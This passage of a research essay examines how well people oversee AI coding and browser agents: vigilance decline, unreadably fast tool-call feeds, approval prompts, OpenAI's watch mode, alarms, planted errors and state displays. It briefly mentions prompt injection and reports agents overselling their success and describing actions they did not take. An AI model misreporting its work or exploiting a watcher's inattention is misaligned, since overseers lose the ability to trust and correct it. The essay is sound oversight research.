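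A more basic difficulty is that if a failure made people more careful only for a while, they should then have returned to the rate in the table's first row, about 39 percent, or four defects out of 11. They resolved one. Perhaps a correct result after a failure reassures people more than having seen no failure at all, but bad luck and hard tasks are at least as plausible explanations. The first row isn't a clean baseline either, because half of its tasks came in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right. The idea that failures briefly re-engage people deserves a larger experiment, but the evidence is too weak to design a product around it yet.

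All of these results come from participants reviewing finished code, where taking longer did not make anything worse. They were closer to a developer who returns to a completed run than to one who watches it. The study didn't measure how well people detect errors over time on a live feed.

### Coming back to a run

In the first of Microsoft's three studies, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 participants ran three tasks at once with Magentic-UI. Most wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, but catching up was hard. Nine complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or poorly organised, and one said that after missing the point, "it's hard for me to go back".

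Sometimes they had missed a single small decision. In one task, the agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. It assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the software prompted her and the other because she happened to be watching at the right moment. This is a small point in favour of watching, since others missed the assumption when they reviewed the result, but the second person's catch depended on when she looked.

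The third study tested whether a better record would help. Twelve new participants imagined returning to finished runs and judged whether the agent's answers were right. For half the runs, they saw the ordinary trace, a record of the agent's actions, explanations and screenshots. For the other half, they saw a redesigned version that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

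| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign seems to have helped people find errors faster without making them much more accurate, and it made them more confident when they missed errors. With 12 participants, these results are imprecise, and even the time saving could be due to chance. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy.

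The rise in false confidence plausibly came from the annotations, which the researchers wrote by hand but based on the agent's own account of what it had done. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark beside it. Even a developer who reads such a record attentively can be misled. The problem isn't limited to this design. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error in a preliminary study was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out.

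The same paper describes three trials with the cooking game *Overcooked* in which participants saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the agent's first mistake. The agent had carried on after making it, and they said they had expected it to correct itself later. Something similar probably happened on Volvo's test track, where drivers saw an obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it. Three trials are too few to show how common this assumption is, but people have more reason to make it about an agent than about a car, because agents often do correct their own mistakes.

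None of Microsoft's studies compared people who had watched a run with people who had been away. In the second and third studies, participants judged runs they hadn't started, whereas someone returning to her own task would at least remember what she had asked for and why.

### Keeping up while the agent works

People can have difficulty watching an agent live long before they get tired. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, had 14 people at a large technology company design an agent that ordered from a coffee chain's website. The participants spent 30 minutes building and testing their designs. During a test, the website was on the left of the screen, and a chat panel on the right could show the agent's actions and reasoning.

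Seven of the 14 participants struggled to follow both sides at once. Seven, including some of the same people, missed quick actions such as adding an item to the cart and couldn't accurately recall what the agent had done. One of them reached the checkout expecting one item and found four. Another had turned off the display that highlighted each action on the page and didn't realise that the agent had added four croissants.

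To cope with the overload, seven participants paused the agent to read at their own pace, and one ignored the chat and watched only the website. Another found the reasoning useful afterwards, but while the agent was running she couldn't tell whether it was still thinking, had already chosen something or was waiting for the page to load. The reasoning may therefore be more useful as a record than as live commentary, but a watcher's best chance of stopping an action is to read about it beforehand.

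These observations come from a design exercise, not a controlled experiment. The researchers didn't count how many actions each person could have caught, and people testing their own design have other things to think about. But they were probably more attentive than ordinary users in one respect, since observing the agent was part of their task. The misses seem to come from divided attention, so shorter monitoring periods might not prevent them.

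Slowing the feed might help, but it would have to be very slow. In *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), Su, Brasser and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read three short Java programs. One program appeared all at once, another character by character, and the third in meaningful chunks, with the outline of each piece of code before its details. They recruited 53 people and had usable eye-tracking data from 44.

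When code appeared gradually, people looked at fewer points, but for longer at each, than when they saw the complete program. They also read more nearly from top to bottom, with less jumping around and going back. The longer looks may indicate closer reading, but part of the effect is unavoidable, because nobody can look ahead at code that hasn't appeared yet. Showing the code in chunks also led to longer looks than showing it character by character, which suggests more sustained attention, but scores on the comprehension quiz were nearly identical, at 5.00 and 4.93.

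The researchers also revealed the code at a comfortable reading speed, one word or symbol every 200 to 340 milliseconds. They cite a speed of about 99 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for a current model, which is roughly 20 to 34 times as fast. In interviews, 60 percent of participants said that when ordinary AI tools show code live, they wait until it is complete before reading it. Some tried to keep up and gave up. Others switched to another tab, including one who admitted that staying on one task would be much better.

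Su and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so their study can't show whether people who follow the code as it appears catch more errors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closer to testing this. Their participants supervised an agent while it used websites containing "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. They could override the agent at any time.

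The agent avoided more of these traps when a person was watching than when it worked alone. Live supervision can therefore help, at least when the danger is visible on the page and familiar to people from their own browsing. But some traps still worked, which Tang and colleagues attribute partly to participants' narrowed attention, mental load and limited control over the agent. The experiment was about kinds of trap, and it doesn't show whether people would catch the same trap less often after half an hour of watching.

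### The missing experiment

Two experiments would address the question directly. One would put the same fault early in a streamed run for some people and late for others. The other would compare how well people take over after watching a run with how well they take over after being away. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found neither, but they didn't cover psychology or medical databases, so such an experiment may exist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents that may be relevant.

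The search found some studies that nearly qualify. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a physical robot to stop when they saw it make a mistake, which came in either the first or the second step of its task. They stopped it after about 5 seconds in the first case and 15 in the second, but the researchers measured both times from the start of the task, so most of the difference is the time the robot took to reach the second step. *Handoff Debt* (2026) stopped coding agents at 181 points in their work and had AI models rather than people continue from each one. The same method could work with people, because it lets every participant take over from exactly the same half-finished state.

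An experiment on how well people take over from an agent would need at least three groups: people who watched the agent work, people who did something else, and people who did the work by hand. Without the by-hand group, it couldn't establish an out-of-the-loop problem. It should also measure how quickly people notice a fault separately from how well they repair the damage, because a single score would hide the difference if watchers noticed sooner but repaired the damage no better than people who did something else, which might happen.

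An experiment on the timing of faults would need far more people than any of the studies above. To keep errors as rare as they are in real runs, researchers could plant only one in each run, so each run would provide a single hit or miss. If watchers caught 85 percent of early faults and 75 percent of late ones, a 10-point fall like the average Teichner found, then by a standard calculation researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Planting more faults in each run would reduce the number of people needed, but it would also teach participants to expect them.

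## How far the older findings apply to tool-call feeds

Without a direct experiment on how well people watch AI agents, the best guide is research on people watching other machines. How far that research applies depends on how similar the monitoring jobs are.

| Feature | Radar watch | Airliner cockpit | Car at Level 2 | Tool-call feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal rate | Very low | Callouts common, faults rare | Very low | Small errors common, serious silent ones probably rare |
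| Event rate | Steady sweep | Slow for most of the flight | Continuous | Bursts of events seconds apart |
| What counts as a signal | A known kind of blip | Set altitudes and instrument limits | Mostly visible obstacles | Anything the user wouldn't have wanted |
| Reading load | Almost none | Light | Almost none | Heavy |
| Time budget | Until the blip leaves the screen | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Seconds before a command runs, often hours afterwards |
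| Reversibility | None | Small deviations only | Small deviations only | Often, but not always |
| Lasting record | None | For investigators | For investigators | Readable during and after the run |
| Freedom to pause | No | No | Only by stopping the car | Usually |
| Other work | Little | Radio calls, checklists | Officially none | Usually plenty |

The next table gives the likely effect of each feature on someone watching a feed, and the earlier finding or argument behind that prediction.

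| Feature of the feed | Likely effect | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious errors are rare | Worse detection | People missed 30 percent of targets when one image in a hundred contained one |
| Events come seconds apart | Worse detection | Faster events made people slower and less accurate, though perhaps not less sensitive to symbols |
| The signal is vague | Worse detection | Programmers produced output that exposed a defect but didn't recognise it |
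| There is a lot to read | Worse detection | Half of the people testing a coffee-ordering agent struggled to follow the page and the chat together |
| Commands run within seconds | Worse takeover | Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond, nearly always with an alert |
| Many actions are reversible | Better takeover | Bainbridge argued that the hard cases are systems that can't simply shut down |
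| The record lasts | Better detection, but often too late to prevent harm | Broadbent found no decline when signals stayed in view |
| The user can pause | Better detection and takeover | A half-hour break fully restored performance on Mackworth's clock |
| The user has other work | Worse detection | People missed engine failures when they also had to fly, but not when they only monitored |

The disadvantages of tool-call feeds mostly make an error harder to notice, while the advantages mostly help the watcher deal with it afterwards. So the older findings on missed signals should apply to feeds better than those on poor recovery.

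The biggest difference from the laboratory may be that the signal is vague. Mackworth's participants knew exactly what a double jump looked like, but the same tool call can be right or wrong depending on what the user meant. Richard and colleagues give a military example in which a planning system reorders its priorities, and its output looks the same whether it has received new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. In the invented run, removing "data" is an error only because the developer meant a different folder. Errors should therefore be hard to recognise from the first minute, even if her attention never fades.

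The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Users in the *SWE-chat* logs pushed back after nearly half of their prompts, so they see unwanted results far more often than radar operators saw submarines. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before their programming experiment, and one recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". But others checked only whether the visible result worked, so frequent obvious errors may do little to prepare people for errors that don't show in the result.

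People who can pause while watching an agent can also stop watching. One interviewee scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Another knew that accepting work unchecked was bad and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

### More text than anyone can read

A radar operator could look at the whole screen, but a tool-call feed can arrive faster than a person can read it. In the invented run, 480 tool calls arrive in 40 minutes, or one every 5 seconds. If each comes with 150 words of reasoning, commands and output, the whole feed contains 72,000 words. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At the average speed, one call would take 38 seconds to read and the whole feed would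 take about five hours.

Reading faster doesn't solve the problem. The table includes older estimates for skimming and scanning by the reading researcher Carver. Brysbaert reviews Carver's work and finds evidence for a difference between reading and scanning, but not for the other separate speeds Carver proposed.

| Way of reading | Words a minute | Time per call | Calls covered in 40 minutes, out of 480 |
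| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow end of the usual range | 175 | 51 seconds | 47 |
| Average | 238 | 38 seconds | 63 |
| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 30 seconds | 80 |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 20 seconds | 120 |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 14 seconds | 173 |

Scanning covers the most calls, but it only works if the reader knows which words to look for. The figures are also for ordinary prose, and file paths and error logs may well be slower to read.

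The developer therefore has to sample. If she reads 63 calls chosen at random, she has a 13 percent chance of reading the deletion. If she recognises 85 percent of the bad calls she reads, her overall chance of catching the deletion is about 11 percent. If fading attention lowers the 85 percent to 75, a fall like the average in Teichner's laboratory studies, her overall chance drops to about 10 percent. That drop of about one percentage point is much smaller than the reduction from leaving most calls unread.

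She can improve these odds by choosing what to read. The wrong folder name is in one of the 480 commands, and if they average 8 words each, she could read just the commands in about 16 minutes. She would still have to remember that "data" is the folder she needs, without the reasoning to remind her. But what she chooses to read, and what the display makes easy to find, could matter much more than how long she has been watching.

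#### Is the invented run realistic?

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In the median step, the model took 4.9 seconds to generate its output and the tools took 0.1 seconds to run, which is close to the invented pace. The model produced a median of 214 tokens per step, or about 160 words by the usual rule of thumb, although this includes reasoning that users may not see. The median step also took in 875 tokens of new input, much of it probably tool results. So 150 words per call is a reasonable guess, though possibly low for a feed that shows full results.

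The number of calls is less typical, since only one request in a hundred involved more than 113 tool calls. The average interval between calls was 24 seconds, but a few slow calls, such as long test runs, account for most of it. Calls lasting over a minute were 4 percent of the total but took up 85 percent of all tool time. A real feed is therefore more likely to have bursts of text separated by long gaps, which a watcher who stays at her desk can use to catch up. Even so, 113 calls at 150 words each would take 71 minutes to read.

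### Stopping the deletion or undoing it

If the developer reads every call in order, she will be on about the 50th when the agent deletes the folder on call 372, and she won't reach that call until almost four hours after the run began. To stop the deletion, she has to be looking at the newest entry when the wrong folder name appears, 5 seconds before the command runs.

Here is one way those seconds might go. Only the reading time comes from Brysbaert's average, and the other times are assumptions.

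| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Noticing the new entry | 0.5 seconds |
| Reading a 12-word sentence that names the folder | 3 seconds |
| Deciding that it is wrong | 1.5 seconds |
| Pressing Escape | 0.5 seconds |
| Total | 5.5 seconds |

She is half a second late. If the sentence had 8 words, she would finish in 4.5 seconds and save the folder, so the outcome depends on small details. She would also have to act without hesitating, and some drivers on Volvo's test track kept watching an obstacle until they hit it. She has almost no chance of stopping the command once it starts, since 70 percent of Claude Code's tool calls finished in under a second in the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied.

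After the deletion, she can restore the files in last night's backup for as long as that backup exists. But she has only the 5 seconds to save the files she added today, unless there is another copy somewhere.

Taking over later also means more checking. The agent makes 12 calls a minute, so if she stops it a minute after the deletion, she has 12 later calls to check for damage, which takes about 8 minutes. If she finds out at the end of the run, she has 108 calls to check, which takes 68 minutes, though she can still recover most of what she lost.

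With an approval prompt, the developer can take the full 38 seconds to read the call, or look inside the folder first. The prompt also keeps the deletion from going ahead if she does nothing because she is distracted or unsure.

The time she needs for reading depends on how often the agent prompts her. Reading 480 prompts properly would take five hours. If the software prompted her only for irreversible calls, which Anthropic's figures suggest would number about four, she could read them in two and a half minutes. This assumes the software can identify which calls are irreversible.

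People seem to approve very few calls one at a time. For about 253,000 Codex calls, Zhu and colleagues measured the time each call took beyond the tool's own running time, including any wait for approval. The median was 0.13 seconds and the 90th percentile was 0.24 seconds. Nobody can read and approve a command that quickly, so at least nine in ten of these calls must have run without individual approval. The 43 developers came from the researchers' own circle, and more cautious users may approve more calls individually.

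### Do the old problems return?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the old problems return with agents and get worse, and that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The user has to pursue her own goal while monitoring an agent that produces steps faster than she can review them. She starts approving more and reading less. She then gets less practice at the work itself, which makes her a worse judge of the next run.

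If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could reward confident, easily skimmed output, which would encourage more careless approvals.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, so the user has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reply for a live feed but a weaker one for a finished run, which the user can evaluate at their own pace. They also cite evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from monitoring an agent.

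Richard and colleagues raise similar worries about military command. They cite studies of remote supervision in which the time available to intervene was consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a system continuously reassigns tasks as the status of military units changes. The system's output determines how much each officer has to monitor, regardless of staff numbers, and officers have the least time to intervene when events move fastest. The paper doesn't test how well people supervise such systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, also warn that groups of interacting agents could overwhelm oversight faster than people can intervene.

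The case against this view is that a developer can usually pause a coding agent for an hour, read the record and throw the work away. Some oversight relies entirely on this kind of later review. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) describes a coding agent that works by itself on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and records its reasoning, actions and results. Developers intervene by commenting on the changes it proposes, which starts a new session, so nobody has to stay alert while it works.

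Developers reject much of what agents write. In the *SWE-chat* logs, only 59 percent of the agents' code made it into the versions users saved to their projects, and users left out most of the rest.

But users also let flaws through. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when agents had written nearly all of the saved code, compared with 0.12 when people had written it all. Those projects may have differed in other ways, and such scanners make mistakes, so the gap may not come from poor review. The record can also mislead the reviewer. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8 percent of the *SWE-chat* sessions.

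Each side is right about different agents. The older findings should apply with little change where the work can't stop or its effects are immediate, as in military operations, and to agents that send messages or place orders nobody can cancel. When a coding agent works on files with good backups, being slow to take over does much less harm, because people can pause the agent and undo its changes. But pausing and undoing help only once somebody notices the error. In the invented run, the tests pass and the folder looks full, so the developer has no reason to open last night's backup. If she finds out only after newer backups have replaced it, the files in it are gone too.

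### One long watch or many short ones

The classic decline appears over about half an hour of continuous watching, but most agent runs last under a minute. The median request in Zhu and colleagues' logs took 38 seconds, and the median wait before the user's next message was 1.4 minutes. Someone working at those medians would start about 30 runs an hour and spend 19 minutes watching. Because she would get a break of more than a minute between runs, the classic decline should hardly affect her.

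However, counting requests understates how much the long ones matter. The average request took 4.3 minutes, so the shorter half accounted for at most 7 percent of the agents' total working time. The longest tenth, which took over 6.4 minutes each, accounted for at least a third, and requests of about 44 minutes or more accounted for at least a tenth. If errors occur at a steady rate while an agent works, at least one in ten would happen in requests as long as a classic vigilance experiment.

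For people who mostly supervise short runs, the relevant watch period may be the whole working day, because breaks don't erase what they have learned about the agent. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees checked an AI system's work at first and later decided, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Checking could therefore decline over dozens of runs, or over weeks, even if the person starts each run fresh. Researchers could test this by planting the same error in the first and thirtieth runs of someone's day.

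Nobody appears to have measured how fast attention to a tool-call feed fades. The older studies suggest that during one continuous watch, detection could start to fall within 5 minutes, as in some laboratory tasks, or only after 45, as among the drone supervisors with less reliable automation. After 40 minutes, people might miss a few percent of the errors they would have caught at the start, or as many as 30 percent, as in the first simulated-driving experiment. Averaging these results wouldn't show how detection declines with feeds, because the tasks studied had clearer signals and much less to read. Some users also stop reading as soon as the run begins, so they would have no gradual decline to measure.

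## Measures to keep watchers attentive or make them less necessary

The measures below aim to improve oversight of an agent, either by keeping the watcher alert or by changing the job so that less depends on her attention. Most come from other kinds of monitoring work, and researchers have tested few of them with people supervising agents.

### Breaks and fresh watchers

A half-hour break fully restored performance on Mackworth's clock test, and a 30-second interruption every 5 minutes prevented much of the decline in Jenkins's experiment. Jenkins's schedule would put seven breaks into the hypothetical 40-minute run. Pausing the agent during the breaks would make the run three and a half minutes longer. If the agent keeps working, it makes 42 calls unwatched, possibly including the deletion.

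Pausing a coding agent to give its watcher a break is easy, but it probably won't help much, because most runs end before a break would be due. A break also won't help a watcher who has stopped reading because she trusts the agent.

Rotation replaces a tired watcher with a fresh one who knows nothing about the run. Someone who took over halfway through the invented run would need about two and a half hours to read the 240 earlier calls. Rotating mid-run could therefore help watchers notice errors but make those errors harder to understand. Changing watchers between runs avoids most of this problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, rotation and shifts for people who oversee agents, but reports no tests of them.

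### Feedback and planted errors

In laboratory tasks, telling people how well they are doing can reduce or remove the vigilance decrement. An experimenter can give this feedback because he knows when every signal occurred. A developer's software can't tell her which of an AI agent's errors she missed, because if it could detect them, it could already have pointed them out.

One way to keep watchers attentive is to plant errors for them to find. Many airport X-ray machines use *threat image projection*, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The machine then tells the screener that the picture was a test, whether or not she reported it. This gives her feedback, and it also makes threats appear more often, which should counteract the prevalence effect.

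Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from missing targets that appeared in only 1 or 2 percent of images. Several failed, but short periods of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback led people to adopt a better criterion for deciding whether a target was present. They kept it when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. This suggests that planted errors might work better in occasional bursts than scattered thinly through the day.

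Planting errors also leads to more needless interruptions, and signal detection theory can estimate how many. Suppose software adds nine fake bad calls to the invented run, so that about one call in 49 looks bad instead of one in 480. The developer considers catching a bad call 100 times as important as avoiding a needless interruption, and she treats fakes like real errors. Her best threshold, β, then falls from 4.8 to 0.48. With her early sensitivity, her chance of catching the real deletion rises from 78 to 95 percent, but her needless interruptions rise from 13 to 69. She would also stop the agent for nearly all of the nine fakes, and few developers would tolerate so many interruptions for long.

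Fake calls would have to appear in the feed without running, so they would leave nothing to repair. Watchers would practice noticing a problem but not fixing it after they take over.

Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors propose planting errors for people overseeing agents to catch, but haven't tested this. They suggest using the planted errors an overseer misses to decide when that person needs a break, a different task or retraining. This takes fewer planted errors than keeping the overseer constantly suspicious, though a single miss is weak evidence about anyone. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff. Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults in an agent's code to study how people check it, not to keep them alert.

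### Giving the work back

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether people monitor automation better after briefly doing its job. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel for three 30-minute sessions while an automatic routine handled the engine task. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task themselves for 10 minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did so. For the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

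All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that got the task back for 10 minutes of manual work detected significantly more afterward.

This measure could plausibly improve understanding as well as detection, although the experiment tested only detection. A developer who had moved some of the project's files herself would be more likely to know what "data" was for, and the work would give her a reason to care about the folder names.

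Manual work gives up the time that automation would have saved. Ten minutes out of 90 is a small loss when a person can do the task about as fast as the machine, but an agent may do in 10 minutes what takes a developer all day. The manual period in the experiment began after 40 minutes of automation, when the invented run would already be over, so developers would probably have to switch to manual work between runs, for example by doing every tenth task by hand. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend regular work without AI, mainly to preserve skill. No one has yet tested whether it makes people better at spotting an agent's errors in the next run.

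### Checking that the driver is paying attention

Cars with Level 2 automation monitor the driver mainly through a torque sensor that detects small forces on the steering wheel and a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car issues a reminder and then a stronger warning.

Steering-wheel torque is a crude measure of attention because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without moving it enough to register, or nudge the wheel without looking up. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. They received 3,858 attention warnings, about half of which came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

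A camera comes closer to measuring attention. But in Volvo's test-track experiment, some drivers were not ready to act even though reminders kept their eyes on the road.

Driver monitoring can still help people who have stopped looking at the road, though not those who are looking but expect the car to handle the situation. The Uber operator in Tempe was looking down at her phone, and an effective warning might have brought her eyes back to the road in time.

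### Watch mode

OpenAI used a similar idea for Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes *watch mode* as a safeguard for websites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email sites, where the agent might accidentally share sensitive information. OpenAI's launch announcement also mentioned financial services. The agent paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and she could resume it when she came back.

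In July 2025, Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, kept watch mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the mode came on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. OpenAI also used it as one of its defences against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in a web page or message. OpenAI said it might revisit the feature.

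OpenAI's Atlas browser was also supposed to have watch mode. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) describes trying to trigger it on GitHub and a banking site. On both, the agent kept going after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick test in October 2025, but it shows that users couldn't easily tell where the safeguard applied. In December, Fortune (2025) described the feature as requiring users to confirm sensitive actions, which is an approval prompt rather than supervision.

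OpenAI seems to have dropped watch mode. Its help page for ChatGPT agent says the product is no longer available, and Go9x's *What Is the ChatGPT Browser and How Does It Work?*, a weak source, reports that OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the replacement and doesn't mention watch mode. The earlier agent stopped when the user left, but the replacement keeps working after she closes her computer and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation.

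OpenAI doesn't report in either system card whether people in watch mode caught more mistakes. The mode had one clear advantage over an ordinary live feed, since the agent couldn't continue on a sensitive site while the user was away. But a user could keep the agent running just by staying on the page and moving the mouse. The mode could also have paused the agent while a user was reading carefully without typing.

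### Alarms

An alarm can make continuous watching unnecessary if it goes off when something is wrong and people respond to it. In Volvo's related experiments, no drivers crashed when the car warned them before they reached the obstacle.

Alarms in real use also go off when nothing is wrong. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so if a quarter of the alarms were genuine, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. The rest mostly responded to all of the alarms or none.

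Matching is a poor strategy because a person who ignores three alarms in four will ignore most of the genuine ones. It is a serious problem with agents because their bad calls are so rare. The table shows what would happen in the invented run if an alarm detected 95 percent of bad calls.

| Share of harmless calls that set it off | False alarms per run | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- |
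| 5% | 24 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 2.4 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 66% |

The alarm in the middle row stays silent on 99.5 percent of harmless calls, but a developer who answered alarms only as often as they proved correct would answer 28 percent of them, and her overall chance of catching the deletion would be about 27 percent. She might do better, since checking a folder takes less effort than leaving a demanding task, and an alarm that halts the agent is harder to ignore.

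Even an accurate alarm can leave people confused, as the stall warning on Air France 447 did. An alarm that displays only "unusual deletion" would leave the developer to work out which folder the agent deleted, why it mattered and what the agent has done since.

Coding agents already come with alarms of a sort, such as failed tests and error messages. These work for failures that somebody thought to test for, but the deletion sets off none of them.

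### Agents that stop themselves

An agent can also stop and ask when it is unsure. Anthropic says it trains its Claude models on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing instead of making an assumption. But an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it has some ability to detect when it might be wrong. In a sample of 500,000 completed runs, it stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and 11 percent of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. To check this, researchers would need to know which runs contained errors and whether the agent stopped before them.

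A well-timed question from the agent helps the user notice a problem without having to find it herself, and helps her understand it by showing what the agent is unsure about. But the agent asks only when it is unsure. In the invented run, it confuses two folder names and confidently deletes the wrong one without asking. Agent-initiated stops therefore help least with confident mistakes, which are also the ones a watcher is most likely to accept.

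The user also has to be able to take over once the agent has stopped. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes got a request to take over the browser but couldn't, in some cases because the interface had frozen.

### Asking only before irreversible actions

Software can require approval for certain kinds of action, whether or not the agent has doubts. Some products now pass routine approvals to an automatic classifier, so the user sees fewer prompts. If irreversible actions are as common as Anthropic estimates, prompting only for those would leave about four prompts in a run of 480 calls.

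OpenAI's tests of Operator give the best numbers on what errors confirmation prompts might prevent. OpenAI first ran the agent without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person, an incorrect food order and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date.

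OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 percent. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation 92 percent of the time when it should have. If these results are comparable, users would have to catch about 98 percent of the mistakes they were asked about for a 90 percent reduction. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46 percent. The 90 percent figure therefore seems to reflect how often users had the chance to prevent a mistake more than how often real users would prevent one.

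Later agents asked about as reliably. OpenAI reported a rate of 94 percent for an updated version of Operator. For ChatGPT agent, the rate was 91 percent overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 100 percent for completing financial transactions. Neither these tests nor the 93 percent acceptance rate for Claude Code's prompts shows whether people read the question.

A prompt alerts the watcher that a decision is due but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to make it. If the prompt reads "Set a medication reminder for Tuesday?" and the right day is Wednesday, she can catch the error only if she remembers the right day.

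### Showing the state of the work

Users mostly care about what has changed, but a tool-call feed shows them what the agent did. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system that displays the changes. For each item in a task, it shows the value the user wants, anything that must stay as it is, and what the application currently displays. A user who postpones a meeting, for example, can specify that her flight booking must not change.

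A separate AI model checks fresh screenshots before TaskVM counts a task as complete, so the agent can't declare success on its own. TaskVM also labels actions as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that a further action can make up for them. Sending a message is compensatable, for instance, because the user can't unsend it but can send a correction.

In an automated test of 36 tasks, TaskVM fully completed 21 and an ordinary agent using the same model fully completed 18, but TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long. TaskVM restored an earlier state in 4 of its 6 trials that required this, while the ordinary agent failed to do so in all 3 of its trials.

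Yang and colleagues had 37 people use TaskVM and a chat interface, and replayed recorded runs so the agent made the same mistakes with both.

| | TaskVM | Chat interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the agent (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Feeling able to correct or redirect it (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Questions about the state of the task answered correctly | 56 of 66 | 44 of 60 |
| Correct interventions at the critical moment | 12 of 35 | 12 of 35 |
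| Median time to intervene | 85 seconds | 66 seconds |

TaskVM made people feel more in control and more trusting, but it didn't make them intervene correctly more often. They may have understood the task better, but only eight people answered questions with both interfaces, and the difference among them could easily be chance. The difference in how long people took to intervene could easily be chance too. Higher trust without better interventions could be harmful, since all the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track trusted the automation highly.

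However, the equal number of correct interventions is also weak evidence that the interfaces work equally well. By the end of the tasks, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat interface, one with neither, and nobody with both. If success with one interface were independent of success with the other, the chance of nobody succeeding with both would be about one in a billion. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how individuals intervened, but this doesn't explain why nobody succeeded with both. Something in the study's design, such as the order of the interfaces or the tasks people got with each, probably decided most of the results. The order may have mattered because 19 people started with TaskVM and 18 with chat, which is close to the split in successes.

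A display like this might have helped in the invented run. If the developer had listed "data" as something to preserve, a check of the folder could have revealed the loss even though the tests passed. But she would have had to think of listing it beforehand, and a check limited to what is visible on screen might miss the loss because of the placeholder files.

### Minute 31 under three arrangements

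To compare the main options, suppose the agent is about to delete "data" at minute 31 and the developer has one of three arrangements.

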